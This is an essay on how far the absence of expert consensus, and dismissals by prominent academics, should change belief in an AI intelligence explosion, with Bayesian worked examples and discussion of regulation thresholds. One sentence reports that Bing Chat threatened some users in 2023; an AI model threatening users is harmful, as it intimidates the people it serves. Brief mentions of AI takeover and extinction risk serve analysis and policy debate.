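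Pedersen and Kallestrup conclude that absence of evidence is evidence of absence where coverage is good. They are inclined to think that Donald Rumsfeld, the former US defence secretary, was wrong to tell critics of the Iraq war that "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" when nobody could produce evidence of weapons of mass destruction. That slogan applies less when people have looked harder for something.

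The inference that experts would agree by now if an intelligence explosion were going to happen depends on there being experts who study the question. There are some, but they are few, and most of them started recently.

Coverage is worse, because AI companies hold the best data and decide what to publish. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) notes that Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing Chat threatened some users in February 2023. A company could also stay quiet about how much its AI systems speed up its research. Pedersen and Kallestrup agree with fellow philosopher Axel Gelfert that evidence also has to spread beyond the people who first find it, but confidentiality agreements are meant to prevent that.

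Researchers have also had little time to reach agreement. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that continents move, and geologists didn't accept it until around 1970. In 1940, their failure to agree after 28 years didn't show that he was wrong, because the decisive evidence was on the ocean floor and nobody had collected it. The decisive evidence doesn't exist yet for some parts of the intelligence explosion claim, such as whether gains would continue after ten more doublings.

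The silence condition fails, because anyone who follows the news has heard famous scientists say that an intelligence explosion may be coming. There is no agreement, but agreement takes much longer to form than a single report takes to appear. Only the receptivity condition is easy to grant, since a real consensus would be front-page news.

### From 30% to 28%, or to 8%

Bayes' rule shows how much the lack of agreement should change a reader's confidence in the claim. For example, a reader might give the claim a 30% chance of being true and then learn that experts have reached no consensus that it is.

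| | Young field | Mature field |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of no consensus if the claim is true | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Chance of no consensus if the claim is false | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| The reader's probability afterwards | 28% | 8% |

In the young field, the probability that the claim is true and consensus is missing is 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27. The probability that the claim is false and consensus is missing is 0.70 × 0.98 = 0.686. If consensus is missing, the probability that the claim is true is therefore 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.686), or about 28%, so the lack of consensus barely lowers it from 30%. In the mature field, 0.06 replaces 0.27 in this calculation, and the probability falls to about 8%.

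The 0.98 reflects an assumption that experts rarely agree on something false. A reader who thinks they do so 10% of the time, perhaps because hype can influence a whole profession, would use 0.90 instead. In the young field the two probabilities are then equal, so the lack of consensus should not change her mind.

The first row depends on Goldberg's conditions. A figure of 0.20 would be reasonable for the claim that a common painkiller causes heart attacks, if millions of people had taken it for decades and many independent teams had published trials. If the claim were true, those teams would very probably have noticed and agreed. A figure of 0.90 suits a question that a few people have studied for a few years, with the best data held privately and the decisive test not yet run.

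Good published his paper sixty years ago, but for most of that time hardly anyone worked on the question, and no AI systems were doing research, so there was nothing to measure. A reader who still thinks sixty years was plenty of time might choose 0.60, which gives 21%.

The right column also changes with time. If AI companies published their data and independent economists spent ten years measuring the feedback loop, a continued lack of agreement would show much more in 2036 than it does now.

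The 8% is based on there being "no consensus that the claim is true", which includes the case where experts agree that it is false. In the mature field, if the claim is false, the 0.98 might consist of a 0.60 chance that experts agree it is false and a 0.38 chance that they don't agree either way. If the claim is true, the 0.20 might consist of 0.02 and 0.18. On these numbers, a reader should drop to about 1% after learning that experts have rejected the claim, but only to 17% after learning that they haven't agreed either way. Surveys show no agreement against an intelligence explosion, so even someone who thought the field was mature would be wrong to go as low as 8%.

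### Acting before a field exists

In *AI Timelines* (2021), Karnofsky argued against waiting for a consensus before acting. He was then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and he put the chance of "transformative AI" (AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future) at more than 10% by 2036 and about 50% by 2060.

According to Karnofsky, these figures don't contradict any expert consensus, because no field is devoted to the question. Forecasting AI draws on computer science, neuroscience, economics, history and probability theory, and no job or degree covers them all. He thought relying only on AI researchers would be like relying on solar or oil companies to forecast climate change. He also doubted that the question would ever suit a university department, since it is more like predicting an election than explaining how governments work. If he is right,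 a mature academic field may never develop, however long people wait for one.

Karnofsky imagines a sceptic who wants to wait until hundreds or thousands of experts have criticised each other's work and reached a consensus like the one on climate change. Karnofsky replies that there may not be time. He also thinks that a claim attracts better criticism once people take it seriously, so acting on it is a way to find out whether it is wrong. And he can't see how any true idea would become accepted if everyone ignored ideas that lacked a consensus.

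Contradicting no consensus does little to recommend a claim, since a forecast that aliens will land in the 2030s doesn't contradict one either. In his third reason, Karnofsky also treats research and policy as if they needed the same standard. Investigating twenty strange hypotheses to find the one that is true takes few resources, and ideas usually move from the fringe to acceptance this way. But restricting an industry because of each hypothesis would be an expensive mistake in nineteen of the twenty cases.

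Karnofsky had more support for his forecast than someone forecasting aliens would. Open Philanthropy had published technical reports on the main steps of his argument and commissioned outside experts to criticise them. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, which looked for faults in his essay, concluded that his probabilities were reasonable given those reports and that credible experts had reviewed all but two of the reports.

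Karnofsky took some confidence from nobody having found a fatal flaw in the argument. This is Goldberg's inference again, now used to support the claim, that if the argument were badly wrong, we would have heard by now. Commissioning reviews makes it more likely that we would hear of a flaw. But Karnofsky admits that the people with the best objections may find the whole idea too silly to discuss, in which case their silence is no evidence that the argument is sound.

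Since 2021, economists, forecasters and organisations such as METR have begun to study how fast AI could improve itself, so Karnofsky's description of the field as empty is less accurate than it was. There is still no expert consensus, so his claim does not contradict one.

### Probabilities that nobody can check

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) don't object to people forecasting AI catastrophes, but they don't want governments to rely on the forecasts. They write about human extinction, though much of their argument would also apply to an intelligence explosion.

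They see only three ways to justify a probability to someone who doubts it. The first is to count past cases, as car insurers do, but there are no past cases of extinction by AI. The second is to calculate from a theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk of a catastrophic asteroid impact because they understand the physics and have observed thousands of small impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. The third is personal judgement, which a forecaster can back up only with a good record of past forecasts.

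Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even an excellent forecasting record wouldn't help us judge forecasts of rare events. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but the second never reports a probability below 1%, so he overstates a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. Under a standard scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would score better.

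Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that the available estimates are far apart. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%, while three-quarters of superforecasters put it at 1% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor say policymakers should ignore surveys that simply combine researchers' estimates. They also argue that a liberal democracy shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

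A reader of the essay replied that uncertainty is a problem for both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk of extinction. If nobody can estimate that risk, it is hard to see how they know what would increase it. They promise to defend the claim in a later essay, but it would need the same kind of support that they ask of their opponents. A government can't avoid the problem by doing nothing, because doing nothing is sensible only if the risk is low enough.

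Their criticism also applies less to forecasts of an intelligence explosion than to forecasts of extinction. In the METR pilot study on a threefold speed-up of AI progress, the two groups' medians were 20% and 8%, a factor of two and a half. In the 2022 tournament, the medians for extinction were 3% and 0.38%, a factor of eight. Neither 20% nor 8% is tiny, so the problem with rare events mostly disappears. If events of some kind happen 8% of the time, fewer than a hundred of them would usually be enough to show that a forecaster who says 8% is better than one who says 20%, but there aren't a hundred comparable events.

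Economists can, however, already measure small accelerations in AI research, much as astronomers learned about large asteroid impacts partly from small ones. Extrapolating from these accelerations to an intelligence explosion is much less certain than extrapolating from small impacts to large ones, but the measurements give forecasters some evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves approve of forecasting AI milestones and economic effects, and the amount by which AI speeds up research is both.

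Others who distrust the numbers want something better. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, accepts that experts' guesses may be the best evidence, but recommends additional ways to quantify uncertainty that don't require a probability. A rough range is often enough for a decision. For example, someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella doesn't need to know whether the chance of rain is 60% or 80%.

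### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues worry about the opposite mistake, arguing that governments that insist on strong evidence before regulating AI may never get it, because the evidence that appears by itself is skewed. Companies publish what suits them, and researchers study the effects that are easiest to measure. A harm that has never happened leaves no data, and a run of successes can be misleading. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before its crew died on the tenth.

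They also suspect that some demands for evidence are a way to stall. They invite readers to guess the sources of three statements, which are hard to tell apart. Two come from opponents of action on tobacco and on global warming, and the third comes from a 2024 letter against an AI bill in California.

To solve this, Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with AI (for example, by banning some uses), from process regulation, which limits how they go about it (for example, by making them keep records and report accidents). They accept that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone substantive regulation, but consider it a reason to introduce process regulation sooner. They list 15 goals, including outside risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers.

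At least two of the 15 would help with the question of an intelligence explosion. Developers would have to register advanced systems, even if they never released them, and document how they use their computing power. If detailed enough, those records could include how much companies spend on running AI systems to do research, a figure Cunningham and colleagues couldn't find anywhere. The records would improve what Goldberg calls coverage, so a continuing lack of agreement would be stronger evidence against the claim.

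The history in their paper deserves more suspicion than the policy, because they chose their cases knowing how each one ended. The US Surgeon General had concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, so the doctor who asked Congress for more evidence in 1965 was disregarding evidence that already existed. The same request could be fair when nobody has measured the danger. Governments have also acted too early. In 1976 the United States vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and stopped after doctors linked the vaccine to a rare paralysing illness.

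This reply is a strong argument against a ban but a weak one against requiring companies to keep records. Casper and colleagues answer two objections to such a requirement. The first is that it would burden companies, and they respond that the largest developers have already promised to do the most demanding parts. The second is that it would lead to harsher laws, and they respond that this would happen only if the information persuaded lawmakers, which is how evidence-based policy should work. Their first answer is weaker because it hardly applies to smaller developers that have made no such promises.

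### Consensus before regulating, or before building

Some members of Congress objected that there was little scientific evidence for the catastrophes the California bill aimed to prevent. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, saying that regulation had to be based on evidence and science. Karnofsky's imagined sceptic goes further and wants a consensus that the danger is real before anyone acts.

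In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, organised a Statement on Superintelligence with the opposite requirement. The institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* gives the full text. The signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only with strong public support and a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will proceed safely and keep the technology under control. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) describes superintelligence as AI vastly more capable than humans and lists the political strategist Steve Bannon among the signatories.

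If 60% of experts think companies could build superintelligence safely and 40% think they couldn't, a government that waits for a consensus on danger would allow companies to build it, while a government that waits for a consensus on safety would ban it. If a consensus needs 95% agreement, as Vickers suggests, then the outcome depends entirely on what the government does by default whenever the share of experts who think it is safe lies between 5% and 95%.

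Neither requirement distinguishes between experts who are divided, experts who are unsure and experts who haven't looked. Researchers might lack a consensus on safety because they had found serious dangers, or because nobody had yet worked out how to test for them. The ban would continue in either case. Supporters of the statement would say this is intended, since they don't want anyone to build something so powerful while its safety is unknown.

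Scientific agreement often takes decades, as it did over continental drift. If an intelligence explosion compressed years of progress into months, experts would have very little time to agree before the outcome was settled.

### The costs of error and the burden of proof

The burden of proof falls on whoever loses if the evidence is inconclusive. Societies place it differently depending on which mistake they fear more. In many countries a company must show that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it, because a bad drug can injure thousands of people before anyone notices. Someone who writes a pamphlet doesn't have to show that it is harmless before publishing it, because giving officials the power to approve pamphlets would do more harm than most pamphlets do.

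The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Taken literally, this means that a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, and a jury should convict only if it is at least 91% sure. The general rule is to act if the probability is above

C / (C + L)

where C is the cost of acting when there was no need, and L is the cost of failing to act when there was. With C = 10 and L = 1, this gives 10/11, or 91%.

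The same rule gives a separate threshold for each response to a possible intelligence explosion. The costs below are invented and in arbitrary units, and L is the benefit of the response minus its cost.

| Measure | C: cost if no explosion was coming | L: net benefit if one was | Worth doing above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies report how much research AI does | 1 | 49 | 2% |
| Government inspectors work inside the companies | 40 | 160 | 20% |
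| All companies halt for two years | 300 | 300 | 50% |

The reader who moved from 30% to 28% should support reports and inspectors but not a halt, just as she would have before she heard about the missing consensus. If she had treated the field as mature and moved to 8%, she would support only the reports. So expert opinion can change a decision only if it moves the probability across a threshold, and the costs determine where the thresholds are. Supporting a measure with a threshold of 2% doesn't require an expert consensus, or even a majority.

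People who seem opposed often agree on this much. Casper and colleagues criticise an article by 17 researchers, five of whom had unlisted ties to companies, that called for evidence-based AI policy. But in the passage they quote, the researchers ask for a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal policy". That is close to Casper and colleagues' own view that ignorance can justify postponing substantive regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. Reporting requirements are good candidates for such policies.

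There is more disagreement about measures that restrict freedom. Narayanan and Kapoor say the burden of evidence falls on people who want the government to impose such restrictions. This is a reasonable default when someone's actions mainly affect themselves. It is less convincing when a company's product could harm people who never agreed to the risk, which is why governments don't apply it to drug companies.

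The table's assumptions about harms and benefits are also open to dispute. If a halt would do ten times as much good as the table assumes, its threshold falls from 50% to 9%, and the reader whose probability is 28% should support it. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that some people treat extinction as almost infinitely bad. That lowers the threshold almost to zero, and the same reasoning would justify drastic action against any imaginable threat. They also believe that restrictions on AI development would probably make extinction more likely. If they are right, L is negative for a halt and no probability could justify one. Anyone who relies on a huge or negative L should give evidence for it, just as forecasters should for their probabilities.

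Waiting for agreement also carries risk, and how much depends on when better evidence will arrive. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) expects the most basic disputes about AI to remain unsettled until it is too late to change course, and he calls for a pause now. He was chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, and he puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%, without claiming precision. If he is right about the timing, waiting for a consensus means accepting whatever happens by default. But a reader who puts the chance of an intelligence explosion at 28% and accepts the figures in the table could agree with him about the timing and still oppose the pause.

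## When it is reasonable to discount a prominent academic

In 2008 the psychologist Steven Pinker said there was "not the slightest reason" to believe in a coming singularity, the period of superhuman intelligence that an intelligence explosion would bring about. People who expect an explosion often reply that such critics have never studied the argument, so their opinions don't count. This is sometimes true, but an inventor of perpetual motion machines can say the same about physicists who ignore him. People who make this reply therefore need a test for whose opinion counts, and it should be one that some critics would pass.

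### Noise and error

A critic's verdict provides almost no evidence about a claim if he would have given much the same verdict whether the claim was true or false, because its likelihood ratio is then close to 1. The verdict may still be correct. A doctor who tells every patient with a headache that it is nothing serious will nearly always be right, but patients who know she says this to everyone learn nothing from hearing it.

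Suppose a reader gives a claim a 30% chance of being true and then hears from one of two critics.

| Critic | Chance of dismissing it if it is false | Chance of dismissing it if it is true | Reader's probability after a dismissal | Reader's probability if the critic doesn't dismiss it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges at a glance | 0.90 | 0.85 | 29% | 39% |
| Has studied the argument | 0.80 | 0.30 | 14% | 60% |

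Bayes' rule gives the last two columns. A dismissal from the first critic barely changes the reader's estimate. He is better than the second critic at rejecting false claims, but he rejects true ones almost as often. The reader learns more on the rare occasions when he doesn't dismiss a claim.

Weak verdicts add up, though. If ten critics who haven't studied the argument independently dismiss the claim, the reader's probability should fall to about 20%. About 17 such critics count as much as one who has studied it. She can ignore them as a group only if they share a source. Ten professors who all repeat one magazine article count for little more than one, which leaves her probability near 29%. Academics who dismiss an intelligence explosion probably fall between these two cases, because many of them remember the same broken promises about AI.

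Discounting a critic doesn't make the claim more likely, so a reader who gave it a 30% chance should still give it 30%. Weak objections would support the claim only if they came from someone who had looked hard for strong ones. If an able opponent had a 60% chance of finding a serious flaw in a false claim, and a 20% chance of seeming to find one in a true claim, her failure to find one would raise the reader's estimate from 30% to 46%. A believer who discounts a critic for never having looked for serious flaws can't also treat that critic's weak objections as evidence for the claim.

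### What an outsider can check

Nobody can observe how a critic would have judged the claim in a world where it was false. In a 2001 paper, Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that a novice can use to choose between experts who disagree:

1. the arguments each side gives, and how well it answers the other's
2. how many other experts agree with each side
3. what people who assess experts think of them, including their credentials
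4. their interests and biases
5. their track records

Track records seem the most promising basis for discounting an academic, but nobody has a record of forecasting intelligence explosions. Even long-standing opponents' predictions are hard to score. Robin Hanson, an economist who doubts that one AI project could suddenly outpace the rest of the world, debated the subject at book length with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks one could and who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* later compared their predictions with events, which required judging which remarks counted as predictions. It kept mostly those that a debater had made more than once, and warned that it might have missed important ones.

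The number of experts on each side doesn't settle the matter either, and both sides have interests that could bias them, which leaves arguments and credentials to judge by. Goldman thought that a novice who can't follow the technical premises may still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other only repeats himself, though the first may just be the better debater.

The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne uses the term "epistemic trespassing" for passing judgement on a question outside one's field of expertise. Linus Pauling, who won a Nobel Prize for chemistry, did this when he promoted large doses of vitamin C against colds and cancer. Ballantyne points out that many questions need the evidence and skills of several fields. The possibility of an intelligence explosion is one of these, so almost everyone who judges the whole claim is trespassing, including its supporters. It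 would be silly to ignore them all, so it makes more sense to ask which part of the claim a critic's training covers, and to give the rest of the critic's opinion only as much weight as the arguments for it deserve.

### Disagreement between equals

Philosophers have mostly studied a simpler case, in which two people have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. In David Christensen's example, two friends work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45, and each has been right equally often in the past. Christensen thinks both should become much less confident in their answers. Adam Elga agrees that they should give each other's answers equal weight. Otherwise, either friend could treat each disagreement as a sign that the other had made a mistake, and so credit herself with an excellent record without ever checking a bill.

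Thomas Kelly objects that this ignores how well each friend reasoned. If the bill does come to $43 each, the friend who added correctly has better grounds for her answer than the one who didn't, and she may stay somewhat more confident. Kelly's advice is hard to use because the friend who made the mistake also thinks she added correctly.

Christensen therefore wants people to judge an opponent's reliability without relying on the reasoning in dispute, which is hard to do. On LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, one commenter in the discussion *The Rhythm of Disagreement* admitted losing respect for Pinker because of what his opinions implied about his general competence. The commenter conceded that this method was "incestuous" but asked what would work better.

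The method can be consistent with Bayes' rule. Suppose a reader thinks she is equally likely to be listening to either of the two critics in the table. If she starts at 30%, a dismissal lowers her probability for the claim to 22% and makes her 58% sure that the critic judged at a glance. A reader who starts at 90% falls only to 86%, and becomes 71% sure that the critic judged at a glance. Both have updated correctly. But if the second reader does this with one professor after another, she will end up with a low opinion of the whole profession, and her only evidence will be that it disagrees with her. She needs a sign of carelessness that doesn't depend on who is right. She could check, for example, whether the critic can describe the argument in terms that its supporters would accept.

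### For and against modesty

Some people think nearly all such discounting is a mistake. *Are Disagreements Honest?*, by Hanson and the economist Tyler Cowen, reviews the mathematical work on disagreement. The central result of that work is that honest truth-seekers who start from the same prior beliefs can't knowingly go on disagreeing. People knowingly disagree all the time, which suggests that many of them trust their own judgment more than they can justify.

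LessWrong Wiki's *Article summaries* describes a simple version of the modesty argument, in which two honest people who disagree should both move to the average of their opinions. Yudkowsky rejects it. If a biologist who was 99.9% sure of evolution met a creationist who gave it 1%, both would have to move to about 50%, which would leave the biologist much worse off. He accepts that people should take other opinions into account, but thinks two people who aren't equals shouldn't adjust equally. In his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria* he added that experts sometimes work under incentives that keep them from correcting an error, and that someone who always defers to them could never notice the error. His main example was the Bank of Japan, whose monetary policy he and some economists had thought too tight.

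Gregory Lewis defended modesty the same year. He thinks a person's considered opinion should follow the opinions of everyone at least as well placed to judge, weighted by reliability, with her own reading of the evidence counting as just one more. Creationists are no problem for this version because they would get hardly any weight. Lewis's strongest point is that cranks also dismiss experts by saying "they haven't studied it", "they have bad incentives" or "they can't follow the argument", so a person who relies on these excuses needs some reason to think she is better than a crank at telling when they apply.

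They disagree less about an intelligence explosion than this suggests, because Lewis's rule needs weights, and choosing them again raises the question of which experts to discount. The rule still restrains people with extreme opinions. If someone's own reading of the evidence gives 90%, but the best-informed people on all sides average 30%, she should act on something much closer to 30%. She should also tell others about her 90%, keeping the two figures separate as Lewis recommends, because the average gains no new information if everyone reports only the average.

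### Pinker, Chollet and Thorstad

Pinker supported his verdict in 2008 by saying that being able to imagine a future is not evidence that it is likely or even possible. The Daily Omnivore's *Rapture of the Nerds* (2012) quotes him listing domed cities, underwater cities and jet-pack commuting among the "futuristic fantasies" of his childhood that never arrived.

The principle is correct, but it applies to every technology that hasn't been built yet, including those that later are. A sceptic could have said it about aeroplanes in 1900. Pinker also chose his examples after seeing which ones failed, and left out video calls, which his generation also grew up hearing about. His remark is better understood as advice on what probability to start from. Someone who gives an intelligence explosion an 80% chance because the story is vivid should start lower, but the remark adds almost nothing for a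 reader who arrived at 30% after allowing for the failure of most bold predictions.

This is a reason to discount the remark, not everything Pinker says about AI. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Pinker argues at greater length that people who fear a machine takeover are attributing a human appetite for power to machines, although intelligence doesn't come with any particular goal. A supporter can say which step of that argument she rejects. But the argument is about danger, and an explosion could happen whatever goals the machines had.

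François Chollet, who created the widely used AI software library Keras, published the essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" in 2017. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was "profoundly annoyed" by it but found some of its criticisms valuable. Yudkowsky answered it in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He praised Chollet for sticking mostly to the subject, quoted him passage by passage, and said he was only judging Chollet's arguments, not making the whole case for an explosion.

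Chollet argued, for instance, that general intelligence doesn't exist, because a mathematical theorem shows that no method beats random guessing across all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied with a coin. If it has come up heads M times and tails N times, an old rule by Laplace puts the chance of heads on the next toss at

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

Averaged over every possible sequence of heads and tails, this rule does no better than guessing, as the theorem says. But if the coin lands heads 73% of the time, the rule gets close to 73% within a couple of hundred tosses, and it would do just as well if the coin landed heads 7% of the time. The real world has patterns, so some methods work on far more of its problems than others do. For example, people have walked on the Moon and octopuses haven't, even though human brains didn't evolve for that task.

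That refutes Chollet's argument from the theorem, and Yudkowsky's answer to another of his examples is nearly as good. Chollet noted that children who grow up without human company don't develop normal human intelligence, and Yudkowsky replied that evolution had no reason to prepare us for a childhood that almost nobody had, so the example shows little about what a designer could build. Chollet had a better argument elsewhere in the essay. He wrote that science already improves its own tools, yet its progress has stayed roughly steady while the effort going into it has grown exponentially. This is the dispute about returns to research effort again, and a reader who stopped at the theorem would miss it. Chollet's title claims much more than his arguments can support, but his verdict is still informative because other people can check each of its premises.

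Thorstad does even better, naming the supporters he is arguing against and describing their models in detail. In one of these models, by Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad then points out that the supporters haven't given a reason to expect such growth to continue through many orders of magnitude.

Thorstad also writes that the falsity of the hypothesis "should be uncontroversial", while allowing that others may disagree. A critic who dismisses everything would say something similar. When Riley Harris summarised the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter asked what evidence, short of the explosion itself, Thorstad would accept, which is the right question to ask of any critic. Good estimates of returns well above 1 would weaken his case, even if he didn't say so, provided they held up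 as AI took over more of the research. The table's second critic is a fair model of him, although 0.3 may be too low for someone who thinks the matter should be uncontroversial.

Elsewhere in that discussion, people on both sides appealed to economists or dismissed their views. One participant told supporters who cited growth models to publish in leading economics journals or defer to the literature. Another predicted that economists would reject the premise as crazy without engaging with it. Nobody could know that without asking economists, and several have since worked on the question.

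### The argument over "snap judgment"

The best-known case of supporters discounting academics began on LessWrong in November 2009. In *Less Wrong Q&A with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Hanson asked why most academic experts in related fields who had considered Yudkowsky's main arguments didn't accept his main claims. Yudkowsky asked who had considered those arguments, apart from Hanson and people like Bostrom, who largely agreed with him.

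Hanson pointed to the AAAI panel, whose chairs had just reported overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky said he hadn't looked closely at the panel's work, but by default he expected "snap consideration and snap judgment" from such people, with no attempt to break the problem into parts. He felt little need to explain why they disagreed. When Hanson quoted the interim report, Yudkowsky replied that it listed no arguments. He said there were smart people on the panel, and mentioned Horvitz, but added that academics had every status incentive to dismiss whatever sounded silly.

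Hanson replied that world-class AI researchers almost certainly knew things about the future of AI that Yudkowsky didn't. He wrote that it was "hubris of the first order" for Yudkowsky to call the topic his own field and treat them as outsiders. Each man was in effect accusing someone of going beyond their expertise, and each had a point, because the question didn't belong to any one profession.

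A comment defending the snap-judgment assumption called it only a starting point, to be dropped as soon as a real analysis appeared. That makes it much more reasonable than it first sounds. A bare verdict from people who might have been protecting their field's reputation deserves little weight. But Yudkowsky could have obtained more evidence by sending an email. At least one panelist, McAllester, had thought about a chain reaction in AI and took it seriously. Yudkowsky said he would gladly have answered questions from Horvitz, but he hadn't tried hard to get senior researchers' attention because he didn't expect them to give it. Another commenter complained that he also hadn't written up his key arguments for a standard journal.

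If a reader whose estimate is 30% can't tell whether a dismissal came from the first kind of critic or the second, she doesn't know whether to lower it to 29% or 14%. Assuming it came from the first kind is an easy way to avoid finding out. Yudkowsky was entitled to give the panel's verdict little weight, but he had poor reasons for not asking.

Hanson finished by asking what a neutral observer should conclude if she could see only each side's credentials and effort. If she would trust Yudkowsky's conclusions much less than Yudkowsky did, then he must believe his arguments were better than they looked from outside, and he should wonder why nobody had noticed. Someone objected that Hanson rejected expert opinion on cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival. Hanson agreed it was a good test case and said "they laughed at Galileo too" is hardly a strong argument for a contrarian. A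 user called komponisto thought outsiders could start from a contrarian's association with respected people and then assess the arguments. Hanson answered that most people can't assess them. That was true of most readers in 2009, but it is less true for a question such as whether each doubling takes longer than the last.

Two years later, *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* (lukeprog, 2011) listed objections on the same forum, with replies beside them. LessWrong readers were unimpressed. Stuart Armstrong suggested calling it a list of criticisms of criticisms, and lavalamp asked where the good opposing arguments were. XiXiDu claimed that his objections were better than those of the "Tech Luminaries".

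A pseudonymous commenter called antigonus, who had no visible credentials, made a better argument. It was essentially Ben's point that each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Supporters who practise rebutting famous people's offhand remarks will come to believe that their opponents have no better arguments.

### Supporters, cranks and promoters

The same standards apply to eminent supporters. A futurist might endorse the claim with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.85 if it were false. That endorsement would raise a reader's confidence in the claim from 30% to only 31%. Thorstad counts the AI pioneers Good and Ray Solomonoff among the hypothesis's defenders, along with Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. Their support shows that the idea isn't confined to cranks, but it adds little to the case for acceleration unless they had some evidence about it. Good's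 argument left out the step about how large each improvement would be.

In 2009, Yudkowsky held up the philosopher David Chalmers as an outsider who had analysed the issues piece by piece. Chalmers's argument is neatly laid out, but its most important premise rests on a single example. The premise is that more intelligence always brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. According to Harris, Chalmers supports it by observing that Alan Turing's small advantage over the average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing almost nothing. Thorstad answers that one such leap doesn't show that every later leap would be as productive. Harris adds that some of Turing's contemporaries were probably cleverer than he was, yet didn't design the first computer.

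Supporters are also called cranks, and some critics call the singularity the "rapture of the nerds". First Things' *Singularity Watch* quotes a magazine's reason why a mere journalist should doubt the inventor Ray Kurzweil's claim that some people now alive will live indefinitely: "because we all know it's wrong". The magazine's complaints about his reasoning come afterwards. John Horgan, in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, counts Yudkowsky among the smart people whose beliefs he finds preposterous, though he interviewed him and let him answer.

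Topher Hallquist accused the LessWrong community of "crackpot tendencies", mostly on the evidence of opinions Yudkowsky held. Slate Star Codex's *Contra Hallquist On Scientific Rationality* replies that Margaret Sanger's belief in eugenics is a poor criticism of Planned Parenthood today, and that Isaac Newton also held some very odd beliefs. This reply works for arguments, which anyone can check without trusting the person who made them. It works less well for testimony, because if someone asks us to trust his judgement, his other judgements are relevant.

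Others suspect that supporters are after money. In the 2009 discussion, a user called timtyler, who himself expected an intelligence explosion, suggested that Yudkowsky's institute was creating an atmosphere of fear to attract donations. Michael Vassar of the institute answered that people who sincerely believed in a large risk would also get involved and so benefit from the donations, and asked how many people were getting rich from it. The donations therefore hardly distinguish sincere people from promoters. Vassar was less careful about his opponents' motives, and attributed Hanson's kind of disagreement mainly to libertarianism. Timtyler also suggested that the academics on the panel were reassuring the public to protect their own funding. If all these explanations are correct, none of these people's opinions are evidence about AI.

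A mocking tone is a poor reason to discount an academic's view. Hanson is one of the best-prepared critics of the intelligence explosion, yet in a passage on Luke Muehlhauser's website he compares the idea of a sudden explosion in one laboratory to a "super-villain comic book plot". He then gives numbered reasons, beginning with the claim that new high-level designs have made only a modest difference to performance in sixty years of AI research.

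### Drexler and Smalley

An earlier debate about a self-reproducing technology shows how a scientist's eminence can affect an argument. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler proposed molecular assemblers, tiny machines that would build things, including copies of themselves, by positioning reactive molecules precisely. Richard Smalley, who had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering a new form of carbon, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that such machines were impossible. He said their "fingers" would be too fat to fit where a reaction happens and too sticky to let go of the atoms.

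Smalley was commenting within his expertise, and he knew far more about chemical reactions than Drexler did. But Drexler replied that he had never proposed the fingers Smalley criticized, and that living cells already contain machines that build proteins precisely. When the two debated in *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003, Smalley made a better objection. He said that the machinery of cells works in water, where many materials can't be made, and asked what chemistry an assembler would use. Drexler answered that it would move reactive molecules into place mechanically, without a solvent. Smalley thought this ignored how reactions really work. He ended by saying that Drexler and the people around him had "scared our children", which is a complaint about consequences and gives no reason to think that assemblers are impossible.

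For many officials and journalists, a Nobel laureate's word was enough. Congress did ask for a study of whether molecular manufacturing was feasible, though its 2003 law used a less contentious term, "molecular self-assembly". The National Research Council reported in 2006. Its committee said that what assemblers might do could be calculated in theory, but that nobody could reliably predict the speed, error rates or efficiency they would reach in practice. It neither endorsed assemblers nor called them impossible, and it recommended funding research that could produce experimental demonstrations.

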